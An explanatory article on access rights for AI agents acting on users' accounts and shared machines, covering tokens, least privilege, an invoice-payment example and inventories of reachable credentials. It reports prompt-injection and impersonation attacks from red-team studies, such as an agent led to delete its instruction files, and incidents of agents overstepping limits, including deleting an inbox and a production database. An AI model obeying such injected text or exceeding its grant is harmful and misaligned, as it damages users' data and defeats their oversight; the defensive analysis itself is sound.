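# Access rights for AI agents that act on a person's accounts and on shared machines

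## What an agent holds when it acts for someone

Access rights for AI agents are the rules and technical controls that determine what an agent may read, change, send or spend on behalf of a person or an organisation. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox, a command line or a payment service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to book a holiday, which may browse for recommendations, search for flights, and chat with an airline to arrange the booking.

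When ordinary software acts for someone, a programmer has already fixed which requests it can make, so an administrator can match its rights to its code. With an agent, the user states only a goal, and the model chooses which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs, which other agents to bring in, if any, and when to stop. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent as "a subject that writes its own program". Whoever grants access therefore has to do so before anyone knows exactly what access the task will require.

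In security engineering, a principal is any party that can hold access rights, such as a person, an agent, a service or an organisation. When a principal requests access, a well-built service separately checks who the principal is (authentication) and what it may do (authorisation). South and colleagues imagine an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. After authentication succeeds, the portal treats the agent as a fully capable physician and opens every patient record to it, including a video that this text-only agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat attached to the diagnosis.

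### Sessions, tokens and scopes

Agents mostly get into accounts through a session or a token. A session is the signed-in state that lets a browser or program keep using an account without logging in again. After a person enters a password and perhaps a code from a phone, the website stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site treats any program that sends it as the signed-in user.

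Hiding the password from an agent protects the account less than it seems to, because the agent still has the use of a signed-in session. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for handing whole tasks to an agent, the user types the password into a secure form that feeds a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the model never receives the password, and the sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the remaining cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. A session also normally allows everything the user can do on the site. The site identifies only the user, an arrangement called impersonation, whereas under delegation it identifies both the user and the agent.

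A token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things. Many services issue tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the person to the service, the person logs in and agrees to a list of requested rights, and the service issues the program a token to attach to its requests. People already do this when they let a calendar application read their events, and South and colleagues see no reason why an agent would need a different procedure to do the same. They are more cautious about letting an agent buy a flight. If the card number is typed into the agent's instructions, staying within budget depends on the model's reliability, so they would instead authorise the agent at particular booking services that store the card and can enforce a spending limit.

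A token's scope is the label that lists the kinds of operation the token permits, such as reading mail. Scopes are usually narrower than sessions but still fairly coarse. Wei and Xiong trace what happens to an instruction to send a certain summary to Alice. The system turns it into a token that permits sending mail, and then into a check that the token is valid, which doesn't verify that the recipient is Alice.

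### Permission, grant and effective authority

A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one resource. A grant is the decision to give an agent a set of permissions for a task, with conditions and an end. Zhou and Zhang (2026) define both terms in much the same way in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They distinguish them from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

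A plain request can require several permissions. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records, get it reviewed and deliver it to one recipient. Reading the records takes one permission, which need not include the right to transmit them. The assistant needs another if it processes the records on an outside service, because that sends them to the service. Showing the draft to a reviewing agent discloses it to another principal, and delivering the report releases it outside the organisation.

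Effective authority is everything an agent can cause to happen, whether or not its grant covers it. If the grant covers one folder but the agent can run any command on the computer, its effective authority is closer to the whole computer. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measured effective authority for three coding agents in 13 configurations. It determined which of 599 security-relevant outcomes each configuration could bring about and who had to take part.

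In the Full Access mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, all 599 outcomes were possible without anyone else's involvement. In the more cautious Ask and Auto modes, 597 were still possible, but 279 of those required a second party, which was the user in Ask mode and another language model in Auto mode. The count gives trivial and grave outcomes the same weight, so it doesn't measure danger. It does mean that the protection in those modes comes almost entirely from the reviewer, and so depends on how carefully the reviewer checks what the agent is doing.

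### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a user or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in 1975 among eight principles for designing secure systems, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, because a program can affect only what its permissions allow. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a permission is misused.

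In an airline example from the same paper, a reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list. Boarding staff can print the list for their own flights. If the police ask the reservations clerk for a list, the request has to go to a manager.

An airline can fit access rights to a reservations clerk's job because it knows what the clerk does, but an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. Wei and Xiong point out that, as a result, even rights that match the agent's plan exactly can be excessive. Suppose an agent can write a report either on the firm's own machine or by sending the records to an outside analysis service. Rights limited to what the second plan needs are still excessive, because the report could be written without disclosing the records.

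### The confused deputy

Least privilege concerns how much access a program holds, while Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a problem with whose access a program is using at a given moment. Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Staff had let the compiler write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could name a file of their own to receive the compiler's debugging output.

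One customer supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found them sufficient, and let it write debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no right to access the billing file and did not break into anything. Hardy argues that the code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra right. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which one a particular write should use. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the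 compiler one for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

### Prompt injection

An agent is easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler, which could be misled only by a file name in the right field. Almost any text can mislead an agent, because the model reads both its user's request and the material it finds along the way as language. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In Wei and Xiong's example, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, and a document contains the words "also copy finance-bob". If the agent obeys and its token permits sending mail, Bob gets the summary, even though nobody has stolen a password and the mail service has worked as designed.

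OpenAI tests its agents for prompt injection and warns that its safeguards leave some risk. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* tells users that safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Least privilege limits the loss when an injection succeeds, though it does not stop an injection from succeeding, so how much access an agent has matters even when the agent is a good one.

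### Where agents hold access in late 2026

Agents now routinely work inside accounts that their users are signed in to. OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser for paying subscribers on August 25, 2026. The journalist John Voorhees tried it the next day and found it clumsy, and some sites blocked the login (Voorhees, 2026, *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*). When signing in on an iPhone worked, the agent's browser stayed signed in, and Voorhees could use the same accounts from a Mac.

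Anthropic offers two ways for Claude to use a person's accounts in a browser. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, works in the user's own browser with the accounts already open there. The browser inside Claude's desktop app starts out empty but can import cookies from the user's usual browser. Every site on the import list is selected by default, so the user has to deselect the unwanted ones. Accounts the user signs in to there remain available to the agent in later sessions on that computer. Anthropic strongly advises against using either one for financial accounts. OpenAI, by contrast, lists reconciling invoices among its example tasks and has its agent ask for confirmation before making a payment.

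Companies also offer persistent machines that several agents can share. Cube Computer rents out a cloud computer that keeps running after the customer closes their laptop. The customer can install Claude Code, Codex and about a dozen other agents on it, each with access to the machine's files and tools. Railway's *Cloud agents* describes a similar machine, where users can reconnect and find their earlier work still in place. Unless the agents are isolated from each other, one agent can access files and saved logins that another left behind. Other products avoid this by giving each session its own machine. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, says the cloud version of Cowork works this way.

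Agents also pass work to one another, as when a coordinator divides a task among sub-agents. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a normal feature of agent workflows, and one experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) used the delegation feature of OpenHands, a platform for software agents. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a shared standard that lets agents find and call each other, including across organisations. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for finding and calling outside tools. Wei and Xiong cite a rise from roughly 50 public MCP servers in November 2024 to more than 10,000 by December 2025, but those servers offer tools, so the rise is weak evidence of how often agents hand tasks to other agents.

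### The invoice example

A single office task can involve all three arrangements. For example, a small firm's bookkeeper asks an assistant to find this month's invoices in the firm's mail, pay the valid ones up to $500 each and $2,000 in total, and send a summary to one named accountant.

Three agents do the work. The coordinator divides up the request, the mail agent searches the mailbox for invoices and later sends the summary, and the payment agent pays the invoices. They share one cloud machine that stays on between tasks. The bookkeeper has signed in there to the firm's mail and its payment account, as many people do when they first set up an assistant. The bookkeeper could instead have used a protocol designed for payments by agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists such protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's, the user's authorisation is a signed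 mandate tied to the transaction.

The request already resembles a grant of authority. It names a task, two spending limits and a single recipient, and it implies that the authority ends when the accountant has the summary. The agent's effective authority is much broader. The mail session lets it read years of mail and send anything to anyone in the bookkeeper's name, and the payment session lets it do anything the bookkeeper can do at the bank. So far the $500 limit is only written in a message to the language model, and nothing enforces it.

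A forged invoice for $480 could contain hidden text that causes the mail agent to mark it as valid, and the payment agent would then spend the firm's money on behalf of a stranger who has no access to the account. Even without an attacker, an agent could pay an invoice twice, send the summary to the wrong accountant, or obtain a login on the shared machine that it doesn't need for the task.

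## Check which rules for human delegates still hold

When a firm lets one person work in another's accounts, much of the protection lies outside the software. The bookkeeper in the invoice example could have given the job to a temporary clerk, with the same mail and payment logins, and few people would have thought it reckless. The clerk would know who in the office may give orders and understand why payments have a limit. If the clerk started doing something odd, a colleague would probably have time to step in. A clerk who stole would risk dismissal and prosecution. The clerk is also one person, whom the bookkeeper and the bank can recognise from day to day.

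The law of agency is based on similar assumptions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. An AI agent can do the clerk's tasks without having all of the clerk's properties. Whoever sets up its access has to check which properties are missing and what can replace them.

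### Whose orders count

A clerk can recognise the bookkeeper by face or voice, but a language model receives text, and the usual chat format has a single slot for the user. When several people share an agent, the software writes all their names and messages into that slot. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models this way in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), telling each model every speaker's role. In one test the speakers gave conflicting orders. For example, a chief executive might halt a project while an engineer asked to continue it. The model had to choose which orders to follow, and it lost points for accepting a wrong one or refusing a right one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9.

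The best models can tell whose orders count if someone truthfully tells them who is speaking, but they are less reliable at acting on that knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the speakers agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. In another test, models managed confidential records that only some speakers were entitled to see. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping the records from everyone else fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall for secrecy but only 60.4 for helping the people who had access.

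In a real mailbox or chat channel, nobody guarantees that the speaker's name is true.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers access to six agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to make the agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, memory files and tools. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

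Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in its workspace, including the files that held its instructions. Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

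The agents often obeyed non-owners. One researcher asked Doug and Mira to list files, run commands and transfer data, and they did most of it, although it was no use to their owner. Another told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines. On a further request, it sent the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. One agent refused to give out a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

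A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner by changing a Discord display name. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the name as proof. At the researcher's request, it deleted its memory and instruction files, and it let the researcher rename it and reassign administrator access. A human clerk who had turned an impostor away at the front desk would still be suspicious when the same person telephoned. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such an ID. Having an enforcement point compare the ID before any privileged command runs would be safer still, because the check wouldn't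 depend on the model's memory of the conversation.

Agents also passed bad practice on to each other. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in certain ways. On one of them, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Without being told to, Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, which gave the researcher a way to influence Jarvis too.

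Sharing information between agents could also help. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira complied with the same request. When the two agents discussed it, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira replied that it would stop complying.

Several attacks failed. One agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, whether a researcher hid them in encoded text or in an image, and it ignored fake administrator tags in more than 14 variations. An agent declined to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had already disclosed a bank account number, would not change the number in the stored email, although it was technically able to.

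Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Shapira and colleagues give them little credit for this, because the agents checked the story by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. A thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer.

The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates. The researchers were looking for any way in and did not record every failed attempt. Several of them had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Both the models and OpenClaw date from early 2026, and OpenClaw was buggy at the time. Unrestricted command access also allowed some damage that a narrower set-up would have blocked. The study does show that an agent may check identity properly in one place and not in another, so access shouldn't depend on the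 agent making that check.

### The purpose behind a rule

A clerk who may pay invoices of up to $500 will understand that splitting a $900 invoice into two payments defeats the purpose of the limit. Firms leave many such rules unwritten because people can usually work them out.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents keep to limits that users state only in ordinary language. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For example, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent supplies a list but has already deleted some of them. In every task, the agent was technically able to overstep but could finish the job without doing so. Four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, attempted the tasks in three agent frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort.

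The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best combination of model, framework and effort overstepped in 10.5% of its runs and the worst in 26.6%. The tasks grew out of known failures, so the comparisons within the experiment are more useful than the overall rate, which is not an estimate for everyday office work. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, but the difference was not statistically significant. A person who understood why the limits existed would presumably have taken more care in the harmful cases.

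In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Defences against prompt injection would therefore fail to prevent much of this behaviour.

Asking the user seems to help. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, and those that didn't in 21.6%. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the framework, the level of effort and the field of work. The link may still not be causal, because the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every improper proposal, and a busy person approving requests all day can't be expected to do the same.

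For the bookkeeper, this means turning the purpose of the $500 limit into a rule that software can check. For example, the payment service could add up all payments against the same invoice and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. The agent also needs an easy way to ask about cases the rule doesn't settle.

### Time to step in

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input.

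Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software start-up PocketOS, said in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and all its backups with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The agent's token had broad permissions, and the hosting company, Railway, did not require confirmation for the request.

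Both stories come from the people who lost the data, and two incidents don't show how common such losses are. A careless employee with the same token could also have deleted the database with one command. Still, an office that relies on noticing trouble and intervening needs time to do so, and an agent may act too fast to allow any. The designer has to create that time, for instance by delaying any deletion that can't be undone. The stop control also has to work when the agent isn't following instructions. Yue's commands from the phone went to the same program that was already not following the earlier instruction.

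### Someone to hold responsible

The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit gives a clerk a reason to behave. An agent has no job or savings to lose, so a sanction can only fall on people and organisations, and it's often unclear which. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than its owner pressed the agent Ash to delete an email, and Ash wiped its own mail set-up, which the owner had to reinstall. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who had configured no access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model.

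*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes substitutes for sanctions. Agents would have a public record of past performance, and a required deposit would be forfeited if the work was bad. Agents with a poor record would face spending caps and closer supervision.

This could influence a company that rents out agents and wants more business. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could cheat by accepting only easy jobs to build up a good record, and that one operator could create many false identities. The scheme also does little for the bookkeeper, whose own firm set up the three agents and would bear any loss. A named person at the firm should be answerable for the grant, and the limits have to prevent bad payments, because the threat of punishment won't prevent them.

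Responsibility also depends on knowing who acted. An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and any of these can change while the name stays the same. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could even rewrite their own instructions. One of them, Flux, once mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. A human employee already has a distinct identity, but a designer has to give each agent a unique identifier and record which model and instructions it was using when it acted.

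### Roles and one-time consent

Technical models of access control also contain assumptions about the delegate. Wei and Xiong trace five generations of these models, each designed for the computing of its time.

| Generation | How it decides | What it assumes | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access matrices and capabilities, 1966–76 | By listing which program may do what to which object | Trusted code fixes the requests | The model's output determines the requests |
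| Mandatory policies, 1973–89 | By labels on data, such as "secret" | Labels stay with the data | The label has to survive summarising and handing on |
| Roles, 1992–2001 | By job function | Code running under a role behaves as expected | The agent interprets the role afresh with each plan |
| Attributes and usage control, 2004–14 | By current conditions and obligations | Each decision can stand alone | One plan links decisions across services and over time |
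| Zero trust and OAuth, 2012–20 | By checking identity and scope at every request | The owner knows what the installed software does | The software composes requests out of untrusted text |

An agent may combine the rights in a role in ways nobody had in mind when setting it up. Suppose a firm has an "accounts" role that allows reading invoices, looking up suppliers and sending mail. An ordinary program with that role might only ever send payment reminders. An agent might use the same rights to mail the whole supplier list to a stranger, and the role would allow each step.

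OAuth's one-time consent has a similar weakness. It suits a calendar application, which makes much the same requests every week. With an agent, the person is approving whatever requests the model may later generate, so consent has to cover a particular task, and the agent has to ask again when its plan goes beyond that task.

Wei and Xiong identify seven "fractures" where the old assumptions no longer fit. One is that limits on each agent don't add up to a limit on the whole task. If two agents are each allowed one purchase, the user may end up with two. In the invoice example, a second payment agent with its own $2,000 limit would double what the firm could lose, unless both agents drew on a shared budget.

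Rules for human delegates can also fail because the text an agent reads influences which access it asks for. Wei and Xiong therefore treat prompt injection as an attack on access control as well as on the model. They propose that permission come only from digitally signed grants, and that everything else the agent reads, including web pages and messages from other agents, be treated as data. A malicious document could then influence which permitted actions the agent chose, but could not add to them.

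They prove this, provided that every action passes through a check and each service accurately describes what its operations do. They acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet for outside services whose workings nobody else can see. They have specified the model but not yet measured it in use.

### How much of the human model survives

Experience with human delegates still has some value. Human delegation fails too, as when firms leave former employees' accounts open or staff send money to fraudsters who pose as the boss. Shapira and colleagues remark that the circular identity check by Doug and Mira resembles what a typical user with little security awareness would do. If people fail in the same ways and organisations still manage to delegate, adapting the existing rules may be the sensible course.

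Tomašev and colleagues do this, starting with the known weaknesses of human delegation. Research in aviation and medicine describes juniors who don't dare to question a senior colleague. Employees also have what management scholars call a zone of indifference, a range of orders they carry out without thinking. Agents have a version of both because their training inclines them to comply. A small misunderstanding at the start of a chain of agents can therefore pass through many of them before one objects.

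The framework has five requirements. The delegator should keep assessing what the delegate can currently do, and should be able to reassign the work midway if conditions change. Records should make it possible to attribute success and failure. Agents would find work by bidding for tasks in markets, and the system should be able to withstand the failure of some of its parts.

The more specific rules are closer to what a small firm could use. Before a task is handed over, it should be split up until someone can check the result of each part. Agents can have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but for high-stakes work they should get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a human has approved it. Long chains of agents should have points where an agent either takes on full liability for everything further down the chain or stops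 and asks the human for fresh authority. In practice, whoever operates the agent would have to bear that liability.

The paper proposes a framework but doesn't report any test of it. Its market mechanisms need an infrastructure of bids, deposits and certificates that a single firm would not build for three agents. But its rules on permissions don't depend on those mechanisms, and they are consistent with Wei and Xiong on the main point. Wei and Xiong also describe their model as an extension of the older ones, and they still compare the agent to staff, calling it "a talented, corruptible employee" whose proposals the system always checks.

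Firms often require two people to approve a large payment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or fall for the same trick. Two agents built on the same model may well do both. Tomašev and colleagues warn about dependence on a small number of models for this reason. Doug and Mira, which both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, confirmed each other's faulty identity check. The second approval for the bookkeeper's payments should therefore come from a person, or from ordinary software that compares the invoice with a list of known suppliers.

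## List everything the agent can already reach

The bookkeeper's three agents already have access that nobody decided to give them, because they can use whatever else is on the shared machine. A grant that overlooks this access could limit one route to the bank and leave another open, so the agents' effective authority has to be measured first. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats effective authority as a set of pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource, such as "delete" and "the March invoices".

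An agent may use access its task doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

### How to take the inventory

Settings pages are a poor starting point for this list, because a setting can block one tool and leave others that do the same thing. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks the agent's built-in file editor. *AuthorityLens* found that the same 537 of its 599 outcomes were possible in both Plan mode and the ordinary Build mode, because the agent could still change files from the command line or hand the edit to another agent. Plan mode in Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

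The same method works by hand on a small scale. The bookkeeper can list the harmful outcomes, such as a $5,000 payment to a stranger or the loss of a year's invoices, and find the smallest group of people and agents able to cause each one. The firm is relying entirely on the model to prevent any outcome that an agent can cause alone, and on the bookkeeper's attention to prevent any that requires the bookkeeper to take part.

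The next step is to look for routes to those outcomes, working from the same computer account and browser profile as the agent:

- Go through the browser's cookies and saved passwords, and list every site where a session is open.
- Search configuration files, project folders and the command history for tokens and keys.
- List the folders the agent can open, including synced cloud drives and anything other agents left behind.
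- For each connected tool or MCP server, find out which credential it uses, as well as which functions it offers.
- Check which network addresses the machine can reach, including office systems that trust anyone on the internal network.
- List the accounts whose passwords someone could reset through any of the above.

Each entry should record what the service allows with the credential, whether it requires anything more (such as a code from a phone), and when the access expires. The dangerous entries are worth trying on something harmless, such as a test file, because labels and documentation can be wrong. The list also needs updating whenever someone connects a tool or signs in to another site.

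Even a careful search will miss some access, so the inventory shows only the minimum an agent can reach. Parkinson and colleagues write that an agent can do more than anyone has recorded because of credentials built into tools, tokens that tool servers have kept, and confused deputies.

### The signed-in browser

A signed-in browser usually gives an agent the widest access, because the agent has the user's rights on every site where the user is signed in. That access grows each time the user signs in to another site.

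The inventory also includes the pages where users give others access to their accounts. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) showed that a short note on a web page can lead an agent to approve a third party's access to the user's account, and that access can outlast the agent's task. Hossen's test service didn't ask for a password or code at that step. Some real services do, which is one reason to record in the inventory whether each service asks for one.

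Misuse of an open session is also hard to notice. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026), who works for the agent-security company Akto, notes that there is no unusual login to raise an alarm. Borah describes an attack on Claude in Chrome that began with a request to summarise an inbox and ended with the victim's Google Drive shared and their Slack, X and Claude accounts taken over.

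Browsers normally keep sites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a web address, and the policy stops a script from one origin reading another origin's data. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read a bank statement in another. The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can copy an account number from the bank and paste it anywhere. An agent can do the same, because it keeps the text of a page in its history and can type that text into another site. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that other browser protections also assume a person is present. For example, browsers allow some actions only after a click, and display the site's address for the user to check.

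Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry private data from one origin to another. An agent first handled private details on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then worked on a page from another origin that contained a planted instruction to reveal them. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote out exactly the targeted data. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of 150 runs, though each pairing of page types had only three runs. When BrowserOS, an open-source browser, ran on GPT-5.4, its leak rate ranged from 3% to 100% across pairings.

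Nearly all the pages were synthetic, so these rates don't describe everyday browsing. In tests without a planted instruction, Wang and colleagues saw no leaks between pages the agent visited one after the other. But when one site's page was embedded in another's, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied data from the embedded page to the outer one every time.

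Agentic browsers differ in how much they expose. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven in January and February 2026. They stole data across sites through ChatGPT Atlas, and found that a successful prompt injection could make the same attack possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. In such browsers, the separation between sites depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox kept sites better separated, but their agents could do less.

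Google limits Chrome's agent to sites relevant to each task. A component that doesn't see untrusted web content decides which origins the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says the first version keeps only one list, of sites where the agent may read, click and type. This keeps unrelated sites out of reach, but it can't separate sites that the task has to connect. For example, to pay invoices, the agent has to carry amounts and account numbers from the mail site to the payment site.

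The inventory should therefore treat all sessions in one browser profile as connected. The simplest remedy is to have fewer sessions. Borah advises keeping email, cloud administration and source code out of the agent's profile. The bookkeeper can't keep email out, but can sign out of everything else.

### A token for one repository's issues

Tokens can also grant far too much access. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository (a project's store of code). The assistant connects through GitHub's MCP server and needs two read-only tools.

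If the user signs in with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Invariant Labs, a security company, reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent could reach the private repositories through the token, even though its task didn't require them.

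GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and a read-only token limited to that repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Each time, someone has to widen the token or issue a new one while the agent waits. Users who tire of this are likely to approve a broad token and leave it in place. A useful inventory shows how much more access the token gives than the current task needs. How to narrow that access is a separate decision.

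Removing tools from the agent's list doesn't reduce the access its token grants. If the agent can read the token and run commands, it can send requests to the service directly.

### A token that PocketOS made for domains

An agent deleted PocketOS's live database on April 24, 2026. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.

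Railway, which hosted the database, agrees about the token. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token was long-lived, had access to the whole account, and was stored on the user's machine.

The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, which made every one "effectively root", with unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes a project token that works in only one environment, so a token for staging should not have reached the live database. Crane is right about limits by operation, since the documentation lists no dashboard token for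 a single kind of operation, such as managing domains.

The loss was also smaller than it first appeared. Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data, when the newest usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says the customer has since got everything back. Railway also changed its API so that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours.

A search of the machine before the agent started would have found the token. Listing it as "for domains" would have missed the danger, because that was only PocketOS's reason for creating it. The inventory has to record what the service allows anyone holding the token to do.

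### Recovery routes

Signing out of an account doesn't put it out of reach if the agent can reset the password. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues single out email accounts as critical because people use them to recover other accounts and to sign in to other services.

An account access graph shows these connections. It has a node for each account and each way of getting in, joined by "and" where a service requires several of these together and by "or" where any one is enough. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) uses such graphs to study the Google and Apple accounts of 185 people. It rates each way of getting in as low, medium or high security. A group joined by "and" gets the highest rating among its parts, because an intruder needs all of them. A group joined by "or" gets the lowest,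 because an intruder needs only the weakest.

Suppose the bookkeeper's payment account accepts either a password and a phone code or a reset link sent by email. An agent that can read the email can use the link, so the phone code doesn't keep it out. If the reset also requires the phone code, the agent can't get in this way unless text messages also appear on the shared machine.

Someone with access to one mailbox can also get into another through its recovery settings. *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021) mapped these settings for 138 email accounts and found loops that allow this in more than a quarter of the set-ups. To find such routes, the bookkeeper can search the mail for sign-up and password-reset messages. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building an access graph automatically from a user's email archive and exported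 account data.

### Reach through other agents

An agent with no access to some data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, or influence an agent that already has access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes how to find these connections. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as a two-way connection, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer.

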